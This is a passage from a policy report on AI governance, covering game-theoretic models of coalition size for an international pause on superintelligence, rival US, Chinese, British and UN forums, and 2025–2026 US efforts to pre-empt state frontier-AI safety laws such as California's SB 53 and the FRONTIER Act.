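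## How many must join, and what rival forums do to membership

Most of the results above are for two players. An agreement on AI may need many more, because companies can train models wherever they find chips and electricity, and a country that stays outside still benefits from members' safety efforts. Economists first worked out how large such a group can become by studying price cartels.

### When nobody gains by joining or leaving

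Cartel members cut their output to keep the price up, while firms outside the cartel sell as much as they like at the higher price. In *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983), Claude d'Aspremont, Alexis Jacquemin and colleagues call a cartel stable if no member would earn more by leaving and no outsider would earn more by joining. They proved that a stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite, although the cartel may be small. The economist Scott Barrett applied the same two tests to pollution treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994).

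Suppose ten countries can each pace or race. Pacing lowers a country's own payoff by 2.5 and raises every country's payoff, including its own, by 1. If *m* countries pace, each of them gets *m* − 2.5 and each of the others gets *m*. A country that paces alone gets −1.5, so no country paces alone. The members of a coalition decide together, and they pace only if that leaves them better off than if they all raced.

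| Members | Each member gets by pacing | Each outsider gets | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 | The members give up, and everyone gets 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | Nobody moves |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | One member leaves and gets 3 |
| 10 | 7.5 | none left | One member leaves and gets 9 |

If one of three members leaves, the other two stop pacing, and the country that left gets 0 instead of 0.5. An outsider that joined the three would get 1.5 instead of 3. Restraint therefore lasts only with three members, though all ten countries would be far better off pacing together.

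A rival forum can draw away one member of a three-country coalition by offering it anything worth more than 0.5. The other two then stop cooperating, and the total for all ten countries falls from 22.5 to 0. Any of the seven outsiders could restore the coalition by taking the empty place, which would raise its own payoff from 0 to 0.5, but each would rather let another country join and get 3 itself.

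In this example the stable size is the first whole number above the cost of pacing. If pacing costs 1.5, only two countries pace, and together the ten get 17 out of a possible 85. If it costs 8.5, nine countries pace and the ten get 13.5 out of a possible 15. Barrett reached a similar result in a richer model where countries choose how much pollution to cut. A treaty attracts many members only when full cooperation would improve little on no cooperation. That is discouraging for AI, where people want an agreement because they think the gain would be enormous.

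The example assumes that each country's restraint adds the same amount of safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is different because one reckless project outside an agreement could cancel the benefit of every member's caution. Suppose that each country gets a benefit of 10 if all ten pace and nothing otherwise. Free-riding then brings no benefit, and a country should pace if it thinks there is at least a 25% chance that all nine others will. If the nine decide independently, each has to be about 86% likely to pace. Game theorists call this kind of problem a stag hunt, and cooperation can collapse if a single government looks likely to leave.

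Both versions are probably partly right. Members can free-ride on one another when the harm grows with the number of careless developers, as with fraud or cyberattacks. MIRI's version fits better when one system could do irreparable damage.

### Penalties, payments and a coalition of the two leaders

In 2025 MIRI's technical governance team drafted an agreement under which states would stop work towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. The team expects the United States and China to found the coalition, along with countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands that control parts of the chip supply chain. It does not expect every country to join, but the founders would put pressure on those that stay outside.

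Penalties can enlarge a coalition. In the ten-country example, a country that races while the others pace gains 1.5, the cost of pacing less its own share of the benefit. A penalty of 1.5 on outsiders would keep all ten in. But if each member's refusal to trade lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.4, three members can impose a penalty of only 1.2, and the outsiders stay out. Five members impose 2, so every remaining outsider gains by joining, and each new member raises the penalty for the rest. The coalition has to reach five some other way before it can grow by itself. If trade with members matters less to outsiders, so that each refusal lowers their payoff by less than about 0.17, even a coalition of all ten breaks up.

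MIRI has reason to think chips give a small coalition unusual power. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the large majority of advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them in a few plants. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that etch the smallest transistors, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory the chips need. Members of the proposed agreement would deny outsiders chips and manufacturing equipment and ban imports of their AI services. Outsiders' existing chips would lose value as they wore out and became obsolete. Members would have to gather their own chips into monitored clusters, partly to stop outsiders from renting them remotely.

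The plan depends on China helping to deny chips to others, but the United States is now denying chips to China. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) describes China's objections to the American rule of 16 November on remote access to chips, which came three days before the two presidents met. If China expects more such rules, it has good reason to build its own supply chain, and a second supplier would weaken the penalty for staying out. MIRI replies that Chinese progress is slow because the hardware is complex. Even so, Washington applies its restrictions inconsistently. It allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 processors to China under licence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

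MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as precedents for dealing with outsiders. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, which it still has despite severe sanctions from most of the world. The sanctions may have discouraged other governments from following it. That would be a success if each country's restraint adds a little safety, but a failure if one reckless project is enough for catastrophe. MIRI therefore proposes going beyond sanctions if they fail, from cyberattacks on a forbidden project to seizing or destroying its hardware. It acknowledges that partial membership calls for more invasive and destabilizing countermeasures.

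Payments are a gentler way to gain members. Three members could persuade a fourth country to join by paying it the 1.5 that it would lose. Each of the three would pay 0.5 and gain 1 from the newcomer's restraint. They could even pay 1.5 to each of the seven outsiders, at a cost of 3.5 per member, and still end up with 4 apiece instead of 0.5. But any of the three could then leave, stop paying and still benefit from the others' restraint. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco showed in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (1993) that payments financed by the members themselves enlarge a coalition only if some countries commit themselves to staying. MIRI would offer newcomers supervised computing power for beneficial uses and would have rich members share the costs of poorer ones. It hopes that the founders would take on most of the monitoring, which is most expensive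 at the start, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to pay for it. If monitoring added 1 to each member's costs, three countries would lose 0.5 each by pacing and would never begin.

To stop members from leaving, MIRI would require a departing state to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its chip clusters and other relevant assets. Afterwards, the state would remain a target for sanctions and sabotage if it raced towards superintelligence. In the ten-country example, this works like a penalty on leavers alone, and a large enough penalty would keep all ten countries in. It also makes joining riskier, so a government that thinks it may one day want to leave may prefer a forum without such a penalty.

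A coalition that starts with the two leaders needs fewer members. Suppose that restraint by the United States or China gives every country 3 and takes 4 from the country that holds back, while restraint by the other eight countries adds almost nothing. Each leader gets 2 if both hold back, 3 if only the other does, 0 if neither does and −1 if it holds back alone. This is the two-player prisoner's dilemma again, and by the condition for the repeated game, both can hold back if they value the next round at least a third as much as the present one. The other eight then get 6 each for doing nothing, which doesn't hurt the leaders until one of the eight gets close to the frontier.

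Neither the United States nor China seems ready to begin. Wilkinson and colleagues see no incentive for the United States to constrain its industry through international agreements when it can regulate at home. China, they argue, cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to the internal parameters of its companies' models. Chip-based inspection, which Aarne and Petrie examine, might meet China's objection, since a device can report what a chip has computed without revealing the model. But it would not give the United States an incentive to join.

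### What outsiders can copy

The dispute over distillation shows how much outsiders can gain. A company that distils puts a large number of questions to a stronger rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. It can acquire some of the rival's abilities without paying for the research behind them. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

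Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The US Treasury has also imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry said on 1 December that the allegation had no factual basis, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*.

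Copying makes it more attractive to stay outside an agreement. If copying is worth an extra 1 to each outsider in the ten-country example, the penalty needed to bring outsiders in rises from 1.5 to 2.5. Copying can also hurt members directly, because an outsider with a cheap copy and no safety costs can undercut their prices. If that lowers the payoff of each of the three members by more than 0.5, they are better off abandoning the coalition. MIRI expects firms facing such competition to lobby their governments against joining.

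But if American developers paused, a Chinese company that relied on distilling their models could catch up with those already released and would then have nothing new to copy. A company with strong research of its own could go on to overtake the Americans. Reuters quotes an unnamed American official who says the US government regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. The official's account makes Chinese progress look less impressive and strengthens the case for sanctions. It also implies, perhaps unintentionally, that an American pause would be less risky than opponents of a pause say.

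### Who belongs to which forum

Governments discuss AI in several forums that cover overlapping subjects but have different members. So far, none has formally replaced another.

| Forum | Who is in | Who is out | Relation to earlier forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel, agreed September 2026 | The two governments | All other states | Revives talks held in Geneva in 2024, now alongside trade talks |
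| Manchester Compact, proposed by Britain in November 2026 | No members yet; Britain will seek agreement in the G20 | Most smaller states, which have no seat in the G20 | Would join the summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed by China in July 2025 | Offered to all states | The United States | Would join the UN's own bodies on AI |
| Political Declaration on military AI, launched by the United States in 2023 | More than 50 governments | China and Russia | Joined the REAIM process |
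| REAIM summits on military AI, 2023, 2024 and 2026 | 35 signatories in 2026 | The United States, China and Russia | Joined the UN talks |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | 128 parties, including the United States, China and Russia | States outside the 1980 convention | The oldest of the six, and still running |

#### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, must make decisions on nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that a written White House statement included the agreement and that the official Chinese summary echoed it. Other nuclear powers were not party to it, though the United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Talks between Washington and Beijing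 on nuclear weapons had stalled by then, and the report describes no process for following up the agreement on AI.

The current US-China dialogue on AI dates from the trade talks of September 2026, where Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session. After Xi's state visit to Washington that month, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House's version did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what one side would have to tell the other.

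Bessent said on 10 November that in the next round the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). For *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, had earlier spoken to people close to the Chinese negotiators. They wanted a shared definition of a major risk, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, consequences for failing to report, and a voice for other countries. A shared definition may matter most, because in the models above, two firms that would otherwise pace together race when they disagree about the size of the danger.

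By early December no public report had confirmed that the two sides had held that round or postponed it. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives 27 November as the confirmed date, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The presidents' November understanding on military AI covers more decisions than the 2024 promise but is less well documented. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included it, so the public knows of it from Bessent's television interview. The Chinese account of the meeting quotes Xi only on the general need to keep AI under human control. Anyone who later accused either side of breaking the understanding would have no text to cite. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on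 which decisions stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

#### The wider proposals

A bilateral dialogue leaves out nearly everyone. When a reporter asked in September whether such a dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang had also called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat, and presented it partly as a way to share the technology with developing countries. Wilkinson and colleagues note that many of those countries care more about access to computing power and models than about safety rules, so the offer may appeal to them. Days before Li spoke, the American government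 had published an AI plan that promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

Britain's proposal is broader in membership than the bilateral dialogue and lighter than a treaty. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so it is one of the few bodies where a compact could cover all the main rivals. But Trump has said his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Burnham could accept vaguer wording to keep the Americans in, or keep the independent checks and probably lose the Americans. Barrett's model predicts this trade-off,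 because in it a treaty that asks for more keeps fewer members.

#### Military AI

Support for the documents produced at the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits has shrunk over time. At the first summit, which the Netherlands and South Korea organized in The Hague in February 2023, more than 60 governments, including the United States and China, signed a modest call to action. The United States also launched its own Political Declaration there, a list of non-binding good practices that China and Russia have not endorsed. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 governments supported a more detailed document, but China did not. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed, and the United States and China both declined.

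There is little evidence that China's absence led the United States to leave. The American government had changed in the meantime, and the later texts asked for more than the first, either of which might explain its departure. The American declaration could also have reduced support for REAIM by giving allies another document to endorse. But many governments signed both, which suggests that the two did not compete much for members.

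All the major powers have stayed in the UN talks on weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human approval. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The drawback, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, is that the parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol.

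Before the review conference of November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, but not on whether it would be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. The UN's secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026.

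### Choosing the friendliest forum

Governments engage in forum shopping when they take a matter to the body whose members or voting rules suit them, much as a litigant picks the court most likely to rule in its favour. At the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution, 163 states backed one in October 2026 calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. States that oppose a binding treaty have an interest in keeping the matter in the forum that needs consensus. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that after the November compromise, some observers and former military officials suggested that governments should be ready to start a new process outside that forum.

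The landmine ban gives campaigners a precedent. In 1996 the parties to the 1980 convention tightened its protocol on mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention, and more than 120 signed one in Ottawa in December 1997. The protocol stayed in force alongside it. Over 160 states eventually joined the ban, though the United States, Russia and China never did. Their absence hardly mattered to most members, since no neighbour was likely to use mines against them. Five members that border Russia left in 2025 and 2026, citing the Russian threat. Rivals in an AI race are more like those five than the other members, because what an outsider does affects them directly.

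The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues in *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity* (2009) that overlapping forums tend to favour powerful states, which can afford experts for each forum and can move a matter to another one when they dislike the result. Overlapping forums can also weaken a strict forum without attacking it or repealing its rules. Suppose, in the ten-country example, that a reputation for responsibility is worth 2 to each government and that only members of the strict coalition have it. All ten countries join, since a member gets 9.5 and a country that left would get 9. A new forum then offers the same reputation to any government that signs a statement of principles. The first country to move there gets 11. Members keep leaving until three remain, and the total benefit from restraint falls from 75 to 22.5.

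That result depends on outsiders being unable to tell the two forums apart. If voters and other governments valued the statement of principles at less than 0.5, no member would leave for it. The Manchester Compact could therefore help or harm a stricter agreement, depending on whether governments can cite their signature of the Compact as a reason to refuse inspections.

### When overlap helps

Several small coalitions can achieve more than a single one. In the ten-country example, three countries pace and seven do not. If three of the seven form a second coalition, each of them gets 3.5 instead of 3, and none can gain by leaving, because its two partners would then stop pacing. Three of the remaining four can form a third coalition and get 6.5 each instead of 6. Nine countries now pace, and the total rises from 22.5 to 67.5. Merging the three groups would undo the gain, because a country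 could leave a group of nine and count on the other eight to continue. Geir Asheim and colleagues similarly found in *Regional versus Global Cooperation for Climate Control* (2006) that two regional climate agreements could sustain more cooperation than a single global treaty.

This works only when each separate coalition restrains its members, and several AI forums have so far produced little more than principles and meetings. It also assumes ten similar countries, but two countries are far ahead in AI. A coalition of three middle powers would therefore add little restraint, although it might add more if its members controlled part of the chip supply chain.

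Overlapping arrangements can also keep restraint going when one of them fails. In the repeated game above, developers with a discount factor of 0.8 stopped pacing when they thought their arrangement had a 60% chance of surviving each round. Suppose they have two such arrangements, either of which is enough to keep them pacing, and can rebuild one that fails before the next round. If failures are independent, both fail in the same round 16% of the time. Restraint then has an 84% chance of surviving each round, and *pd* rises from 0.48 to about 0.67, above the threshold of 0.5.

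The incident channel and the understanding on military decisions both depend on the relationship between the same two presidents, so a crisis over Taiwan could end both in a week. The UN talks would probably continue, but they couldn't warn anyone of a runaway model. Robert Keohane and David Victor make a broader case for overlap in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), arguing that a loose set of institutions adapts more easily than a single treaty when interests differ and knowledge is changing. Wilkinson and colleagues add that past crises produced better rules when institutions and technical staff were already in place. On that view, forums that achieve little now may still be worth keeping if governments keep paying for the staff.

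## Federal law overriding state law on AI in the United States

In a federal country, a higher authority's law can override a lower authority's law on the same matter, which lawyers call pre-emption. A new international forum can draw members away from an older one, but it cannot cancel its rules. Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier AI models, so the American rules that pre-emption could remove are mostly state laws.

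Three states have laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three cover models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Since 2025 the White House and members of Congress have tried several times to override state laws on AI. By early December 2026 none of these attempts had struck down a state law, but Colorado had rewritten its AI law while the attempts were under way.

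### How a federal law overrides a state one

The American constitution makes valid federal law supreme, and federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law in three ways. Pre-emption is express when a federal statute says that states may not regulate some matter. Since the 1960s, for example, federal law has stopped states from requiring their own health warnings on cigarette packs. Courts can also infer pre-emption without such a clause. They find field pre-emption when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room, as with radiation safety at nuclear power plants. They find conflict pre-emption when nobody could obey both laws at once, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. In 2000, for example, the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a carmaker should have fitted an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers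 choose among several safety devices.

Each form requires a federal law, either a statute passed by Congress or a binding rule issued by an agency under power Congress has given it. A presidential order that only instructs federal agencies does not override a state statute. As long as Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, it has not occupied that field, and a state law on the subject has little federal law to conflict with.

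A federal law can also override some state rules and leave others. If it sets a floor, it overrides only weaker state rules, as the federal minimum wage does. If it sets a ceiling, it overrides stricter ones too.

California, for example, gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Suppose Congress set a deadline of 7 days.

| Deadline | Now | Federal ceiling of 7 days | Federal floor of 7 days |
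|---|---|---|---|
| In California | 15 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| In New York | 3 days | 7 days | 3 days |
| In a state with no rule | None | 7 days | 7 days |
| Strictest one for a nationwide developer | 3 days | 7 days | 3 days |

The ceiling tightens California's rule and loosens New York's. Once the New York law applies, the ceiling more than doubles the time allowed for a developer that sells its models in every state. Without the ceiling, that developer would have to prepare a report for New York within three days, and sending California the same report early would take little extra work. A ceiling loosens practice whenever it is laxer than the strictest state rule, even if it tightens the rules of many other states.

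Bills in Congress have set different deadlines. A June 2026 draft allowed 15 days. If states could not set shorter deadlines, that would have left California's rule unchanged and given developers five times as long in New York and Illinois. A July bill allows 72 hours, which would tighten California's rule and match the other two. Barring shorter state deadlines under that bill would not weaken any current state deadline, but it would prevent a state from moving to 48 hours later.

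### From the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

Republicans in Congress made the first attempt in 2025, when they added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill without proposing federal rules to replace them. States could not have enforced most laws that limit or regulate AI models and automated decision systems, though they could have kept laws that made AI easier to use. As part of a statute, the moratorium would have had full legal force, and in the example above it would have abolished both states' deadlines without setting a federal one. Its backers offered to cut it to five years, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. In November, House Republican leaders considered attaching a new version to the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez,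 2025), but that attempt also failed.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflict with national policy and withhold some federal broadband money from those states. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, had 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Moriarty, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, 2026).

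None of this cancelled a state law. The task force can sue, but a judge decides, and without a federal AI statute its lawyers have to rely on the Constitution or older laws. The threat to broadband money gives a state a reason to repeal its law, but the law stands unless the state does so. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, wrote that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

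On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to override some state laws on AI, which the order could not do. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) explains that the framework created no duties for anyone. It matters mainly because it shows which powers the administration would take from states and which it would leave them. States would lose the power to regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", and could not punish developers for what other people do unlawfully with their models. They could still enforce general laws that protect children, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

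#### The June draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would have barred states for three years from keeping or enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model, though states could still have regulated how people and businesses use AI. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to audits every six months by licensed outside organisations.

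A discussion draft has no legal effect, but if Congress had passed this one, the clause would have been express pre-emption. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) suggested that it could reach all three frontier laws. Trahan's office also named a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum thought the line between developing a model and using it could be hard to draw. A law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but one that made companies train or test a chatbot differently before release might not.

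Unions, consumer groups and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the draft. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn a minimum standard into a federal maximum (Roll Call, 2026).

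#### The FTC's theory

On 1 July, more than three months late, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on the statement Trump had ordered. Its reasoning is a form of conflict pre-emption. The FTC argues that users expect an AI system to give them the most accurate answer it can, so a company that secretly steers the answers towards some other goal deceives them, which federal law forbids. On this view, a company cannot obey both federal law and a state law that requires such steering, so the state law has to give way. The FTC (2026) used Colorado's AI Act as its example and called such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

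The FTC would pursue companies that distort outputs towards undisclosed objectives, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State* (2026), so a company that tells its customers what it has adjusted, and why, could apparently obey both state and federal law. EPIC (2026) objected more broadly in its comments that the FTC had not shown that following a state law deceives anybody, and that it has no authority to pre-empt state laws in any case. The statement is also guidance and not a binding rule, as Steptoe points out in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. A company could cite it in court, but a judge would not have to follow it, though it could still make companies nervous about complying with a state law. Even if judges accepted the FTC's argument, it would hardly affect the three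 frontier laws, which require plans and reports, not changes to a model's answers.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills, most of which a House committee approved in July (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). They put the safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and introduced it on 23 July. Section 9 of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children or the states' own purchasing rules.

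This clause is much narrower than the one in June, and it won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the earlier draft, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But it goes further in having no end date. The word "new" in the clause is also ambiguous. If it refers only to obligations that states create after the bill becomes law, California, New York and Illinois could keep what they have. The sponsors intend the opposite, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names those three states' laws as the clause's targets. A court would have to choose between the sponsors' stated aim and the more natural sense of the word.

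The bill would also limit the federal government. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground by any other means. The pre-emption clause has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, so there might be some months when neither the state duty nor the federal one applies.

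On 19 November Trahan published a new summary that replaces the ceiling with what she calls "floor preemption". The bill would override state laws that protect people less than it does and leave stronger ones in force. By 29 November she had not released the full text. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

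A floor is much easier to apply to a single number, such as a reporting deadline, than to a whole law. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft defined a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws in one way, since it did not require that anyone be harmed, and more narrowly in another, since it left out models that deceive their developers, so neither definition is stricter overall. If courts compared such laws duty by duty, developers would have to follow the toughest part of each, which is the patchwork that the industry wants to end. If courts compared the laws as wholes, they would have to weigh a short deadline against a broad definition, and judges would probably disagree about how to do so.

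The bill will lapse in January with the present Congress, so a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most legislation needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, or 290 and 67 if everyone votes. Trump has demanded one federal standard to replace state laws, but a floor would leave the strictest of them in force. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that pre-emption needs support from both parties, and it still does after the election.

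### Colorado and Utah: pressure without a ruling

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The businesses also had to run a risk-management programme, assess the impact of each system every year, tell people when a system was helping to decide about them, explain unfavourable decisions and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. Developers had to document their systems and tell the state's attorney general if they discovered discrimination.

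The federal government and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both challenged the act in court. Before any judge ruled, the legislature replaced it, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May 2026. The new version mainly requires companies to inform people, and it gives them fewer obligations to look for discrimination before it harms someone. EPIC said that the change removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

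This is an unusual case of displacement, as this report uses the term. Colorado's legislature had postponed the 2024 act until the end of June 2026, so the act lost its legal force before it bound anyone. The FTC was still using it as an example in July, although Colorado had already replaced it.

The lawsuits were probably not the only reason Colorado changed its law. Governor Polis had signed the 2024 act with public reservations, businesses had lobbied against it from the start, and the state had postponed it before the executive order. The suits and the threat to broadband money may only have helped opponents who were already winning. Still, Colorado shows that a weak legal argument can be enough to get a law changed when the state already has doubts about it, because defending the law costs money and the legislature can end the dispute by amending it.

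Utah's HB 286 died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it, although no federal law would have overridden it. The bill, proposed by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent.

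Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, SB 5, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, had asked for a veto. Because this pressure came from industry rather than the White House, the case is a weaker test of what a determined state can withstand.

### One national standard or several state laws

How much a national standard would simplify the rules depends on how much the state laws differ. The Future of Privacy Forum compared those laws with the June draft, and the table adds the July text of the FRONTIER Act to that comparison.

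| Duty of large developers | California | New York | Illinois | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Submit to outside audits | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 | Every six months | Yearly, and for the largest a further review at least every six months |
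| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| File ownership details | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

All three states impose the first three duties. Two states require whistleblower protection and two require ownership filings, but only Illinois requires audits. A developer that complies with the Illinois law therefore already does most of what the other two states require, though it must still send its reports to more than one government.

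#### The case for one standard

In support of the industry's argument about cost, the chief economist of the trade group CCIA estimated in November 2025 that pre-emption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, assuming businesses would adopt AI faster. Very little of the total is savings on paperwork, and the assumptions about adoption and productivity are CCIA's own.

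The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. State AI laws cover subjects as varied as deepfakes, workplace surveillance and data privacy, so the total is a poor measure of how much state rules conflict. The FRONTIER Act would leave most of these laws alone. It deals with the part of state law that affects few companies and where the rules are already very similar.

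CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, has a better argument about clarity. He argues that states create uncertainty when they define AI products differently, and that some of their demands conflict. In his example, reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), some laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. Companies cannot resolve that conflict through diligence, but the FRONTIER Act would not resolve it either, because it expressly preserves state rules on protecting minors, including age checks. Schruers also worries about small businesses, but the frontier laws' heaviest duties do not apply to them.

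Supporters of pre-emption also argue that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the United States against its competitors at a critical time. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute made this case in May, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). But writing a report in three days instead of fifteen does not noticeably slow a company that spends billions of dollars on training. Audits take more staff time and require access to sensitive systems, but the FRONTIER Act provides for more of them than any of the three state laws, so concern about speed is hardly a reason to prefer it. The competition argument would be stronger against a state law that restricted training or required the state's approval before release, but none of the three laws does either.

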